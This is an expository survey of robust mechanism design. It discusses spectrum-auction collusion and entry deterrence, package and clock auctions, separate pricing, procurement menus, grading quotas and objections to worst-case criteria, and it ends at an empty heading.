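In an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, the FCC sold three licences, called D, E and F, in each of 493 markets. Bidders chose their own amounts in whole dollars. A firm bidding hundreds of thousands could therefore use the last three digits to write the number of a market, at almost no cost. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, reconstructed a contest between US West and McLeod over Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378:

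| Round | Rochester, MN | Waterloo, IA | Marshalltown, IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod, \$287,000 | McLeod, \$56,000 |
| 58 | McLeod, \$795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West, \$875,000 | US West, \$313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod, \$345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod, \$963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West, \$1,059,000 | | US West, \$62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod, \$69,000 |

US West had shown no interest in the two Iowa licences before, so McLeod could tell from the bids that it was being punished, and from their final digits why. McLeod had to bid \$71,000 more than it had in round 24 to retake both licences. It then left Rochester to US West, which paid nothing for its two Iowa bids because McLeod had outbid both.

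Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the D and E blocks they paid \$2.50 per resident, while other bidders paid \$4.34. The FCC had reserved the F block for smaller firms, and competition there was stronger. The six bidders paid about the same as others on that block, but less once Cramton and Schwartz adjusted for differences between markets.

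It is hard to say how much of this gap signalling caused. Cramton and Schwartz used the markets without signals to predict prices in the markets where a signal had warned off a rival, and found that actual prices there were not appreciably lower than predicted. They do not think this rules out a problem with the format, because firms may signal mostly where competition is fiercest and prices would otherwise have been higher. A threat can also hold down prices in markets where nobody has to carry it out, just as a cartel can profit from the fear of a price war. But some of the gap may instead reflect differences between the six firms and the rest that the adjustment missed, and Cramton and Schwartz stress that their evidence of intent is circumstantial.

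The FCC responded in 1997 by moving to fine one bidder, Mercury PCS, \$650,000 for placing numbers at the end of its bids. It then made bidders choose from nine preset increases, which left little room for codes. In its auction of June 2026, bids above \$100,000 had to be multiples of \$1,000, and bids between \$10,000 and \$100,000 had to be multiples of \$100. Under those rules, US West could not have made either of its coded bids.

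US West could have bid a round number on Waterloo, however, and McLeod would probably still have understood the threat. That kind of threat works only if bidders know who is bidding where. The FCC proposed to hide this information in its 2006 sale of Advanced Wireless Services licences, and the Department of Justice supported the idea. But according to Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, the FCC revealed everything because the sale met certain conditions, which were easy to satisfy. The FCC's *Auction of Flexible-Use Licenses in the Upper C-Band* (2026) notes that all its recent spectrum auctions have kept bidders' identities secret until the end. After each round, bidders see only prices and total demand in each area. These rules block the methods that US West used, but that alone doesn't show that bidders now compete harder.

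### Ten blocks and two bidders

In 1999, Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum in a simultaneous ascending auction. Each new bid had to exceed the last by at least 10 per cent. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Its only serious rival, T-Mobil, noticed that 18.18 million plus 10 per cent is almost exactly 20 million. It bid 20 million on the first five blocks and left the other five alone. The auction closed after two rounds, and each firm won half the spectrum at the same low price. A T-Mobil manager said there was no agreement, but that the firm had interpreted Mannesmann's first bid as an offer.

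The remedies for coded bids would not have helped here. Mannesmann could have made the same offer with round bids of 18 and 20 million, and hiding bidders' names does not help when each firm knows who its only rival is. In a clock auction for ten identical blocks, the two firms would not have needed a signal, because each could have asked for five.

Open bidding may make such a split easier to reach. Cramton and Schwartz discuss an example with two identical items and two bidders, each of whom values the second item as much as the first. If the bidders submit sealed bids and pay a uniform price, they can bid honestly in one equilibrium or take one item each at a price of zero in another. If the price rises openly, the split is the only equilibrium under Cramton and Schwartz's assumptions about beliefs.

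Researchers can rarely measure demand reduction cleanly in spectrum auctions, because they don't observe what the bidders would have been willing to pay. In 2000, John List and David Lucking-Reiley measured it more cleanly by selling sports cards to collectors, two identical cards at a time. Collectors bid less for the second card under a uniform price than under Vickrey's rules, as the theory predicts. These auctions used sealed bids, so the experiment confirms the incentive but does not show how large the effect is in an open auction worth billions.

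A reserve price can make splitting the items less attractive to bidders. In the earlier demand-reduction example, the large firm gained about 2 by competing for both items and almost 10 by settling for one. With a reserve of 8.5, settling for one would earn it only 1.5, so it would compete for both. But the seller has to know roughly what the items are worth to set that reserve. Klemperer also suggests selling fewer and larger lots, which are harder to divide, and notes that Ausubel's clinching rule would weaken the incentive to reduce demand.

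More competition has a larger effect than any of these rules. When Germany used the simultaneous ascending format again in 2019, a fourth company was trying to enter a market with three networks. Bidding lasted 497 rounds and raised 6.55 billion euros.

### Rivals who stay at home

Klemperer argues that most auction theory is of secondary importance to a practical designer because it takes the number of bidders as given. In an ascending auction, a strong firm can always outbid a weaker one, so if bidding is costly, the weaker firm may not enter. A weaker firm that is also unsure what the licence is worth has to worry that it will win only when the better-informed firm thinks the price is too high.

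He illustrates this with the 1995 sale of mobile licences for Los Angeles and Chicago. Pacific Telephone ran the local fixed-line network in California and had a customer database and a familiar brand. It announced in the *Wall Street Journal* that anyone who took California from it would never make money, and it hired a prominent auction theorist to explain the winner's curse to the rest of the industry. Bidding on Los Angeles stopped at \$26 per resident. In Chicago, where the main local phone company was not eligible to bid, the price reached \$31, although analysts considered Chicago less valuable. This pattern matches what theory predicts when one bidder has a known advantage, though two cities do not prove a general rule.

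Six European countries sold licences for third-generation mobile phones in ascending auctions in 2000, with very different results:

| Country | Bidders | For sale | Revenue per person, in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 13 | 5 licences | Over 600 |
| Germany | 7 | 12 blocks | Over 600 |
| Italy | 6 | 5 licences | 240 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 5 licences | 170 |
| Austria | 6 | 12 blocks | 100 |
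| Switzerland | 4 | 4 licences | 20 |

Investors lost enthusiasm for the technology during the year, which explains part of the difference but not the Dutch result, because the Netherlands held its auction between the British and German ones. Britain had four existing operators and five licences, one of them reserved for a newcomer, so entrants had a reason to bid. The Netherlands had five operators and five licences. Only one other firm, the weaker Versatel, bid against them, and a competitor, Telfort, threatened in a letter to sue it for damages if it kept bidding. Versatel quit, the government did not investigate, and the sale raised less than 30 per cent of the official forecast.

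In Switzerland, nine companies had planned to take part in the auction. The government allowed them to form joint bids at the last minute, and within a week only four bidders remained for four licences. Since none could win more than one licence, each paid the reserve price. Per person, this was about a thirtieth of what British and German licences had fetched.

In Austria, the largest operator said publicly before the sale that it would be satisfied with two of the twelve blocks, but would bid for a third if a rival did. The six firms won two blocks each at little more than the reserve price. Germany's sale ended with the same division among six firms, but only after bidding had raised prices enormously. The number of bidders therefore matters less than their willingness to compete.

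Klemperer's remedy is an "Anglo-Dutch" auction, in which the price rises until two bidders remain, who then each make a final sealed offer at or above that price. The stronger firm cannot see its rival's offer and will try to get a bargain, so the weaker firm has some chance of winning and more reason to enter. The sealed stage also lets a firm break a collusive deal without fear of retaliation. Klemperer was promoting his own design, but some independent evidence supports his reasoning. In American timber sales, sealed-bid auctions attracted more bidders than ascending ones and earned considerably more, though only slightly more when the number of bidders was the same. In 2001, Denmark sold four mobile licences by sealed bid in a market with four existing operators, and a newcomer won one.

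When firms submit sealed bids and the winner pays what it bid, they need to know a good deal about their rivals to bid sensibly, and a weaker firm will sometimes beat a stronger one that would have made better use of the licence. Ascending auctions avoid this problem.

The FCC has mainly tried to encourage entry by reserving licences for small firms and giving them discounts and loans. This brought in bidders, but as Klemperer notes, a firm that can avoid paying by going bankrupt has an advantage over one that can't. The FCC now limits a small business's discount to \$25 million per auction. It also charges defaulters any shortfall when it resells a licence, plus a penalty, most recently 20 per cent. Bidders have still defaulted, including on bids worth \$3.3 billion in the 2014 auction, and those licences lay unused for ten years during litigation.

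### Letting firms bid for packages

Package bidding removes the exposure problem. Dana, who had no use for one item without the other, could bid up to 10 for the pair and would either get both or pay nothing.

Package bidding creates a different problem for smaller bidders. Suppose Dana would pay 10 for items A and B together, while Eli would pay 6 for A alone and Fay would pay 6 for B alone. The items should go to Eli and Fay, who value them at 12 in total. But they have to outbid Dana together, and each would like the other to pay most of the cost. If both stop at 4, Dana wins by bidding slightly more than 8, and 2 units of value are lost. Single-item bids would avoid this problem because Eli and Fay would each have to outbid Dana on only one item.

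In laboratory tests, experimenters assign bidders' values, so they can measure efficiency directly. Christoph Brunner, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and John Ledyard compared the FCC's usual format with several kinds of package auction in 2010. Package bidding performed better when items were complements, and a version with clock prices raised the most revenue. John Kagel, Yuanchuan Lien and Milgrom found that bidders made serious bids on only a few of the packages available to them. A package auction may therefore miss the best allocation because nobody bid on the packages it requires. These results support package bidding where complements are strong. Where items are substitutes, the ordinary format does well in theory, and package bidding mainly adds complexity.

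Goeree and Holt designed a simpler version in which the seller fixes the packages before the auction and nests them, such as single regions within a nationwide licence. The FCC used it for one block of spectrum in 2008.

Britain, Switzerland and several other countries adopted the combinatorial clock auction. Bidders first state what they want at rising prices, then submit sealed bids for packages, and winners pay prices based on Vickrey's principle. These payments can look arbitrary, as they can in a Vickrey auction. In the 2012 Swiss sale, Sunrise paid about a third more than Swisscom for less spectrum. Britain used the format in 2013 but returned to simultaneous ascending auctions for its 2018 and 2021 sales.

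### The clock auctions of 2026

The FCC has moved to clock auctions, which keep the rounds, the simultaneous closing and the activity rule of the 1994 design. But the auctioneer now sets the prices, and bidders only say what they want to buy at those prices.

| Auction | Start of bidding | Licences | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 (2.5 GHz) | July 2022 | About 8,000 | Clock, separate price for each licence |
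| 113 (AWS-3) | June 2026 | 200 | Clock, separate price for each licence |
| 115 (Upper C-band) | April 2027 (planned) | 3,248 | Clock for identical blocks, then bidding for specific frequencies (proposed) |

Before Auction 108, the FCC asked whether to use a single round of package bids or a simultaneous multiple-round auction. It chose what it calls a "clock-1" auction. The FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025) explains that the "1" refers to the supply of each item, which is one.

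The FCC kept that format for Auction 113. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites ample support from commenters and explains most of the rules individually. Bidders must stay active on 95 per cent of the spectrum they are eligible for, so that prices reflect real demand. They may name a price between two clock prices at which they would drop a licence, so the clock can move in large steps without overshooting the price at which one bidder is left. The FCC rejected several more flexible rules, such as letting firms switch between licences in a single bid, because too few licences were on offer to justify the extra complexity.

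Clock auctions do not solve the exposure problem. If a firm tries to drop a licence that no one else wants at the current price, the system rejects the request, and the firm may have to buy the licence even though it has lost the neighbouring one that would have made it useful.

For Auction 115, the FCC proposed in July 2026 to sell eight identical blocks in each of 406 areas. Firms would say how many blocks they want, all blocks in an area would sell at one price, and winners would then bid for particular frequencies. Every winner would receive adjacent blocks, which would remove one common source of complementarity. But the single price would still give firms an incentive to ask for fewer blocks. The FCC adopted final procedures in November, with bidding to start on 27 April 2027, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*.

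### How much the seller needs to know

The FCC's opening prices show how little a seller needs to know about values when enough firms compete. In Auction 113, the FCC used a simple formula to set the opening prices of most licences at 1 to 5 cents per megahertz per resident, depending on the area's population. The agency argued that an opening price affects the number of rounds more than it affects the final price. In the four preceding auctions of similar spectrum, between zero and 8.9 per cent of licences went unsold, so the opening prices had seldom been too high.

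Three commenters wanted more protection, and one of them asked the FCC to cancel the sale unless it raised at least \$3.3 billion. The FCC refused because a reserve set too high would have brought in nothing. FCC records show 17 qualified bidders, and Telecompaper's *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum* reports that bidding ended after 22 rounds. The total came to \$3.57 billion, according to SatNews' *$3.57 Billion Milestone* (2026).

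When a seller has only a few serious bidders, the price stops rising wherever they agree to stop, and she may get only the opening price. Five days before the Swiss sale, the government's spokesman predicted revenue of twenty times the reserve price, so the government had an estimate of the licences' value but had not used it to set the reserve. The ascending format's robustness to unknown values depends on competition, which the format does not create and may discourage. It also depends on how the seller divides the spectrum into licences, because the auction can find prices for those licences but cannot correct a division in which most of their value comes from holding them in combination.

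## What robust mechanisms have in common

A linear contract pays one person for output, while an ascending auction sets a price among rivals. The arguments for the two still overlap enough to suggest a common logic, which amounts to four claims about robust mechanisms:

- They turn a fact that holds in every environment, usually about the participants' self-interest, into a bound on the result.
- They leave the use of local knowledge to the people who have it.
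- They have no kink or threshold that an unforeseen action could exploit.
- Their results do not depend on the details the designer is unsure of.

### Testing the claims on contracts and auctions

Linear contracts fit the claim about self-interest closely. Whatever else the agent can do, he will net at least what the known work offers him, and because he is paid a fixed share of output, his minimum payoff guarantees the principal a minimum profit. In a clock auction with private values, a loser leaves only when the price reaches her value, so the winner must value the item at least as much as she does. When many items are for sale and they are substitutes, straightforward bidders' choices likewise limit the loss of total value to one increment per item, but they don't guarantee a minimum revenue.

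Self-interest doesn't separate robust contracts from fragile ones, though. By the support-line argument, any contract with a positive guarantee, including the bonus of 140 in the running example, gets that guarantee from the agent's floor. The claim does rule out the side bets that extract the whole surplus from bidders, because the seller can count on bidders to accept those bets only if they hold the beliefs the seller assumed.

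Linear contracts and ascending auctions require the designer to know less beforehand than fragile mechanisms do. A seller can start an auction clock at zero knowing nothing about the bidders, but to write a side bet she must know which beliefs go with which values. Both robust mechanisms also use local knowledge, but so do many fragile ones. The agent chooses his own action under a textbook bonus too, and side bets use even more of what bidders know, since they draw on beliefs as well as values.

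The case against thresholds comes from contracts, where an agent can gamble to reach a bonus. Even in contracts, the case depends on which actions the agent might have. When he could only respond to a random shock, the best contract had a flat segment. Walton and Carroll also show that if the counterparty has somewhat less freedom than their Richness condition allows, the best contract may be concave, with pay rising more slowly at higher outputs.

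An ascending auction, by contrast, has many thresholds, since staying in one step longer can win a bidder the whole item. This is harmless with a single item, because a bidder who stays in after the price passes her value can only win at a loss. With several items, a large bidder can lower the prices she pays by bidding for fewer of them. US West also did something unforeseen when it wrote market numbers into its bids, but that tactic relied on the freedom to name any dollar amount rather than on a threshold.

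Each mechanism is insensitive to some unknown details and sensitive to others. Under a linear contract, the principal's profit depends on average output and not on the rest of the distribution, but the average depends on what the agent can do. The half share earns her 50 if he does regular work but could earn her as little as 25 otherwise. In a clock auction with private values, the result depends on the bidders' values but not on their beliefs about one another. Insensitivity is worth little by itself, since a seller who gives her goods away earns zero in every environment.

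### Selling goods separately

Pricing goods separately earns the same expected revenue however a buyer's values for them are correlated, and it can also be optimal when the seller doesn't know the correlation. Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, considers a seller with several goods and one buyer, who values any set of goods at the sum of their separate values. The seller knows the distribution of the buyer's value for each good and may offer any menu, including bundles and lotteries. Carroll proves that no menu guarantees more expected revenue than charging for each good the price that would be best if it were the only one for sale.

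Suppose there are two goods, and the buyer values each at 1 or 2 with equal probability. For either good, a price of 1 always makes a sale and a price of 2 makes one half the time, so both earn 1 on average. Separate prices therefore earn 2 in total. The seller could instead offer only the pair, at a price of 3, which the buyer accepts unless he values both goods at 1:

| How the two values are related | Separate prices | Pair at 3 |
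|---|---|---|
| Always different | 2 | 3 |
| Independent | 2 | 2.25 |
| Always equal | 2 | 1.5 |

If the values are always equal, no menu earns more than 2. Suppose a buyer who values both goods at 1 receives $X$ goods on average and pays $t$, which cannot exceed $X$. A buyer who values both at 2 could take the same offer and gain $2X-t$, so he will pay at most $4-(2X-t)$ for anything else. Average revenue is then at most

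$$\tfrac12\,t+\tfrac12\,(4-2X+t)=2+t-X\ \leq\ 2.$$

When the goods differ, the worst case is harder to find. In another of Carroll's examples, one good is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the other is worth 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Pricing the goods separately earns the seller 3 on average. If high values for one good always went with high values for the other, the seller could earn 3.33 by charging 1 for the first good, 3 for the second and 5 for both.

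Carroll therefore constructs the worst joint distribution differently. He generalises Myerson's virtual value to measure what an allocation is worth to one type of buyer, minus the revenue the seller loses because the allocation tempts other types to imitate that type. He then picks a joint distribution under which the virtual value of any combination of goods is the sum of the virtual values of its parts. Under this distribution, the seller gains nothing by making the sale of one good depend on the sale of another.

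This construction is needed because constant revenue does not prove that separate prices are best. Some bundle might earn revenue that varies with the correlation but is always higher. Carroll adds that if the buyer's value for one good depends on whether he gets another, the only optimal mechanism may be one whose revenue varies with the correlation.

Separate prices also contradict the claim about thresholds, because every price is a threshold. If the buyer's lower value is actually 0.99, a seller who charges 1 for each good loses half her sales. Separate prices protect her against an unknown correlation but not against a mistake about either good's distribution.

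Separate prices can stop being optimal if the seller knows a little more. In the first example, if she knows that the correlation is not positive, selling the pair at 3 guarantees her 2.25. But Carroll generated 1,000 random examples with two goods and values from 1 to 5, and separate prices remained optimal in 975 of them even when the seller knew this. Bundling helps more broadly under a stronger assumption. If values are continuous and the correlation is never positive even among buyers whose values fall within particular ranges, then under mild conditions a small, randomly chosen discount for buying both goods guarantees strictly more than separate prices.

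### A fixed price or reimbursement

Governments often buy goods whose cost the supplier can reduce with effort. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied a government that observes the final cost but not what the cost would have been without effort. If the government knows how burdensome effort is for suppliers, its best policy is generally to offer a menu of many contracts and let suppliers with different underlying costs choose among them.

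Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement*, considers a government that knows the distribution of underlying costs but not the supplier's burden of effort. It knows only a minimum for the saving from effort minus that burden. Garrett shows that a menu of two contracts then minimises the highest expected payment. One contract pays a fixed price and lets the supplier keep any savings, and the other reimburses the supplier's cost.

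Suppose the underlying cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100, and the net gain from effort is at least 20. The best menu of this kind offers a fixed price of 60 or reimbursement. If the net gain is exactly 20, the half of suppliers with underlying costs below 80 take the fixed price. The others choose reimbursement, make no effort and receive 90 on average, so the average payment across all suppliers is 75. Reimbursing everyone would cost 80 on average, and so would a fixed price high enough for every supplier to accept. If the net gain is more than 20, more suppliers take the fixed price and the average payment falls, reaching 68.75 when the gain is 30.

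As with a linear contract, a floor on what the supplier can gain limits what the government pays. A contract that lets him keep half of any savings would be riskier. The gain of 20 might come from a single improvement that saves 50 and requires effort he values at 30. He would make it if he kept all 50, but not if he kept only 25.

However, the menu has a kink. If the supplier controls his cost exactly, the menu amounts to paying him the higher of 60 and his cost. Garrett also finds that for some parameters other schemes have the same highest expected payment, but none of them does at least as well as the menu with every possible supplier and better with some.

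Another result suggests that such a short menu may lose little surplus. William Rogerson studied a similar problem in which the government knows more. Chu and Sappington report in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts* that he showed in 2003 that offering a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement achieves at least three quarters of the surplus from the fully optimal contract.

### Grading on a curve

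Sometimes the designer cannot use money. Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, gives the example of a school that lets a teacher grade students. The teacher knows how well each student did. The school knows that he, too, wants better students to get better grades, but it does not know whether he is too generous, too harsh or biased in some more complicated way. Frankel shows that the school gets the best guarantee by fixing the list of grades in advance and letting the teacher decide who gets which.

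Suppose each student's performance is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, and the school wants each grade to match performance, with losses that grow as the square of the error. For a class of two, the school should require the teacher to give one grade of 1/3 and one of 2/3, the average performances of the weaker and the stronger student. However biased the teacher is, he gives the higher grade to the better student, because he would prefer this to the reverse. Every teacher therefore grades as if he shared the school's preferences.

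A more flexible rule guarantees the school no more, because the teacher may care overwhelmingly about giving high grades. Such a teacher first picks the highest grades the rule allows, and uses what he knows about the students only to decide who gets which. The list of grades he hands out then doesn't depend on performance, so the school does at least as well by choosing the list itself.

If the teacher has to grade each student before seeing the next, he cannot rank the whole class. Under a stronger assumption about preferences, the best rule is still a quota, a list of grades that he uses up one at a time. For two students, the grades should be 3/8 and 5/8, which are closer together than if he could rank the students first, because he will make more mistakes.

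The school uses the teacher's knowledge of who did better, because their interests agree on that, but ignores his knowledge of how well the class did overall, because their interests may differ there. The auctions and contracts above leave far more to the participants because payments bring their interests closer to the designer's.

How much the school should leave to the teacher depends on which biases it considers possible. Suppose it knows that his only bias is to want every grade higher or lower by the same unknown amount. It should then fix only the class average and let him choose the grades. Within a fixed average his bias cancels out, and he can report large and small differences between students. The table shows how much of the gap between giving everyone 1/2 and grading perfectly each rule closes when the teacher sees the whole class first:

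| Students | Fixed list of grades | Fixed average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 30 | 94% | 97% |

The second rule fails if a teacher prefers middling grades, because he could give every student 1/2 and the school would learn nothing from him.

### One logic or a family

These mechanisms share less than the four claims suggest. Only the claim about self-interest holds for all of them in some form, and what it delivers varies:

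| Mechanism | What participants do | What follows | Is it proved best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear contract | The agent nets at least what known work offers | A floor on the principal's profit | Yes, among contracts fixed in advance |
| Ascending auction, one item, private values | Bidders stay until the price reaches their value | The item goes to whoever values it most | For total value, but not in general for revenue |
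| Simultaneous ascending auction, substitutes | Bidders are assumed to bid straightforwardly | Total value within one increment per item of the maximum | No, though the loss vanishes as increments shrink |
| Separate prices | The buyer takes each good worth its price | The same revenue for every correlation | Yes, for guaranteed revenue |
| Fixed price or reimbursement | The supplier picks the contract that pays him more | A ceiling on the expected payment | Yes, sometimes tied with others |
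| Fixed list of grades | The teacher ranks students honestly | The same result for every bias | Yes, for the school's guarantee |

The results differ most between the two leading cases, linear contracts and ascending auctions. The contract theorem is about the designer's payoff and shows that a linear contract is the best she can fix in advance. Most of the auction results are about how bidders behave and who gets the items. With many items, straightforward bidding is an assumption, and a large bidder may have good reason to depart from it. If the seller doesn't know what bidders know about a common value, an ascending auction can have a lower revenue guarantee than a first-price auction.

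Brooks and Du look for a common element in the environments instead of the mechanisms. They define the potential of an environment as the most the designer could earn there with any mechanism. They argue that environments with low potential tend to lead to mechanisms that are simple and also work in other environments. If one mechanism's guarantee equals one environment's potential, no other mechanism can guarantee more. Carroll's example with two goods fits this pattern, since pricing the goods separately guarantees 2 and the potential is also 2 when the values are always equal.

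The half share fits less well, because it guarantees only 25 in the running example, while the lowest potential of any technology is 38.2. Only a lottery over shares guarantees that much, so no single worst technology explains why the half share is the best fixed contract. Brooks and Du also admit they have no general definition of simplicity.

Some results can be treated together formally. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) treats selling and delegation in one framework, in which the designer knows the distribution of some of the agents' private information but not of the rest. Walton and Carroll's two conditions cover several kinds of organisation, but Walton and Carroll do not claim to cover every earlier argument for linear contracts. The arguments for robust mechanisms are therefore better described as a related family than as a single logic. In each, the designer looks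 for something participants will do in their own interest whatever the unknown facts are, and chooses rules that make this behaviour serve her aim. She has to work out separately for each problem what participants will reliably do and how well it serves her.

### Carroll's recipe

In his survey, Carroll sets out five steps for finding results of this kind:

1. Start with a standard design problem whose textbook solution looks unrealistic, or whose Bayesian version is hard even to write down.
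2. Write down a mechanism, or a small family of them, that seems reasonable.
3. Find an intuitive argument for why it does well in many environments.
4. Turn that argument into a precise problem, such as finding the highest guarantee, for which the mechanism is a natural candidate.
5. Solve the problem. Either the candidate wins, which makes its robustness precise, or something else does better and the theorist learns something new.

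A mechanism can fail the last step. Carroll and Meng began with the idea that linear contracts give the same incentive after every shock, but found that a contract with a flat segment did better.

Carroll adds that in interesting cases, guessing the worst environment and solving the Bayesian problem for it would not give the same answer. With the two goods, for example, a seller who assumes that the buyer's two values are always equal can offer only the pair at a price of 4 and earn 2, as much as she would from separate prices. But if the values always differ, the pair is worth 3 to every buyer and she sells nothing.

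A theorist who chooses the argument and the problem can abuse that freedom by picking the kind of uncertainty that suits the mechanism he already likes. Frankel shows that a fixed average, a fixed average and variance, and a fixed list of grades are each optimal for some set of possible biases. More generally, for any collection of such totals, he can "reverse-engineer" an environment in which the best mechanism fixes those totals.

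The best way to sell several goods also depends on what the seller does not know. In Carroll's model, she does not know how the buyer's values for the goods are correlated, and she should sell each good separately. In Rahul Deb and Anne-Katrin Roesler's model, she knows the joint distribution of values but not how much the buyer has learned about his own. If the goods are symmetric, she then gets the best guarantee by selling them all as one bundle. *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2021) compares the two results, and Deb (2026), in *Robust Multidimensional Screening*, also stresses that different ways of modelling robustness can lead to qualitatively different solutions.

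Neither seller is more robust in general. A shop with sales figures for each product but no records of what individual customers buy together resembles Carroll's seller. A firm launching products that customers have never tried may be closer to Deb and Roesler's. Similarly, a school can use a teacher's past grades to check whether he shifts every grade by the same amount or gives nearly everyone a B before it decides whether to fix the average grade or the whole list of grades.

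## Objections to judging mechanisms by the worst case

Suppose one mechanism earns a designer 1 in every environment, and another earns 2 in every environment but one, where it earns 0. The first has the higher guarantee, but a designer who thought the bad environment unlikely would probably choose the second. Brooks and Du use this example to criticize their own approach.

Some economists also object that real decision-makers rarely maximise such an extreme worst case. Carroll doesn't think this objection is serious, because people rarely have a complete prior and maximise expected payoffs either. Actual behaviour lies between the two and is hard to model, so he regards both extremes as useful approximations. He adds that a guarantee need not be anyone's goal, since an economist can treat it as a mathematical property of a mechanism. On that reading, the theorem on linear contracts doesn't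 imply that an employer who offers one has worked out her worst case.

This reply works less well for games in which several people face such uncertainty, because the criterion then has to describe how they behave. Carroll finds it hard to believe that each player would be unsure about the environment but certain that his opponent shares his uncertainty. Decisions made over time also cause difficulty, because a plan with the best guarantee today may not have the best guarantee tomorrow. The principal who drew a 20 per cent share and then preferred to offer half had this kind of problem.

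Brooks and Du recommend that designers check whether the worst case is plausible. In some common-value auctions, for example, the seller's worst case is that the bidders could work out the item's exact value by pooling what they know. A seller who finds this far-fetched can rule it out and look for the best guarantee over the remaining cases.

### Choosing the set of environments

Ruling out cases gives the modeller a lot of freedom. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, point out that any mechanism optimal under some prior also has the best guarantee over a suitably chosen set of priors.

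A seller can justify any price by choosing which distributions of the buyer's value to consider possible. Suppose she wants to charge 80 for an item. She can consider every distribution under which the value is at least 80 with probability 1/2 or more. A price of 80 then earns at least 40 on average under all of them. No mechanism can guarantee more, because the set includes the distribution under which the value is 80 or 0 with equal probability, and no mechanism can earn more than 40 on average under that distribution.

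Brooks and Du answer that a model's inputs should be things its user can specify from data or reflection, and that the worst case should cover only the rest. A seller whose records show that half her customers were willing to pay 80 has a reason to consider only the distributions of values consistent with that fact. But the rule constrains the modeller only if he settles the set of distributions before seeing which mechanism performs best. Carroll's recipe reverses this order by starting from the mechanism.

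### Guarantees that fail just outside the set

Even a sensible set can give a misleading guarantee. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's median value is 80. The best guarantee is again 40, and only a price of 80 achieves it. But if the median is 79.99, the buyer might value the item at 79.99 half the time and at 0 otherwise. At a price of 80, the seller would then sell nothing.

Ball and Kattwinkel call a guarantee robust if it still roughly holds under every distribution close to the set. Two distributions are close if moving probability a short distance, or a tiny amount of it any distance, turns one into the other. They find that several well-known results fail this test, including some on pricing, persuasion and delegation.

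These failures tend to occur when the worst-case distribution puts positive probability on particular values, as with 80 and 0 above. The optimal mechanism is then tailored to those values. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that in a broad class of problems with payments, a positive guarantee is never robust if it comes from a worst-case distribution with finitely many values. The designer leaves some type of buyer with no gain, so a type who values the item slightly less walks away. Such a mechanism is simple because few types require few options, so its simplicity is not evidence that it is robust.

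The seller is safer if her information concerns averages. If she knows the mean of the buyer's value and a limit on the mean of its square, her best policy is to draw a price from a continuous range, and that policy's guarantee is robust. An error of 0.01 in the buyer's possible values changes the mean only slightly, and moving a tiny probability to a higher value restores it. Raising the median in the example from 79.99 back to 80, by contrast, would require moving half the probability.

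Linear contracts pass the test as long as the agent's share is positive. If regular work costs 26 instead of 25, the guarantee of the half share falls only from 25 to 24. Durandard and colleagues study an agent who can try several actions in turn, paying the cost of each, and then hand over whichever output he likes. In that setting, a contract that pays nothing below some threshold can guarantee the principal the entire surplus from the known work, which is 75 in the running example. But this contract fails the test, because if the work costs 25.01 instead of 25 and the agent has no other action, he doesn't start and the principal gets nothing.

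Ball and Kattwinkel's remedy is to add every distribution within a small distance of the original set and find the best mechanism for the larger set. They apply it to Bergemann and Schlag's regret-minimising seller. If she knows that the buyer's value is between 0.5 and 1, she should charge 0.5 with probability 0.31 and otherwise draw a higher price from the density $1/p$. Her regret is then at most 0.35. But a buyer with a value of 0.49 never buys, which leaves the seller with a regret of 0.49.

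Now suppose she allows for an average error of 0.006 in the buyer's value. Instead of charging exactly 0.5 with probability 0.31, she should spread that probability over prices between 0.43 and 0.5, using the density $2/p$. Her regret rises to 0.36 for values above 0.5, but falls to 0.37 for a value of 0.49. Assuming that values start at 0.49 would not have solved the problem, because she would then charge exactly 0.49 too often. She still has to decide how large an error to allow for, but the guarantee of any given mechanism changes only gradually with that choice.

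### Ties and dominated mechanisms

When several mechanisms tie for the best guarantee, one may dominate another, meaning it does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

Chung and Ely defended dominant-strategy auctions for the revenue they guarantee when the seller doesn't know the bidders' beliefs. Tilman Börgers replied in 2017 that all these auctions are dominated, because the seller can add side bets. Suppose two bidders, Ann and Bob, disagree about how much a third bidder, Cara, values the item. The seller can let Ann and Bob bet with each other on Cara's bid and keep a small fee. Cara has no stake in the bet, so she still bids honestly. If Ann and Bob agree, they don't bet and the seller loses nothing.

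Carroll concedes that the worst-case criterion therefore doesn't really select the simpler auction, but thinks that showing the auction meets the criterion can often still teach us something. Brooks and Du worry more about where such additions lead, because a mechanism that exploited every possible pattern of beliefs would need a vast set of options, and they doubt that people would play it as intended.

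*Undominated Mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2024) gives an example without bets. Two bidders' values are each uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller doesn't know how they are correlated. Among standard auctions with dominant strategies, a second-price auction with a reserve drawn uniformly between 0 and 3/4 gives the best guarantee. If both bidders value the item at 0.3, it sells 40 per cent of the time, and the seller earns 0.12 on average. She could instead give each bidder a 40 per cent chance of buying at 0.3, and earn 0.24. With similar changes at other ties, honest bidding remains a dominant strategy, and she earns the same as before when the values differ.

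This improvement matters only if the two values are exactly equal with positive probability, so ignoring it may lose little. Rejecting dominated mechanisms also doesn't settle which mechanism to use. Börgers and colleagues show that with a single buyer, and no information about his value except its range, every posted price, fixed or random, is undominated.

### The case for hard environments

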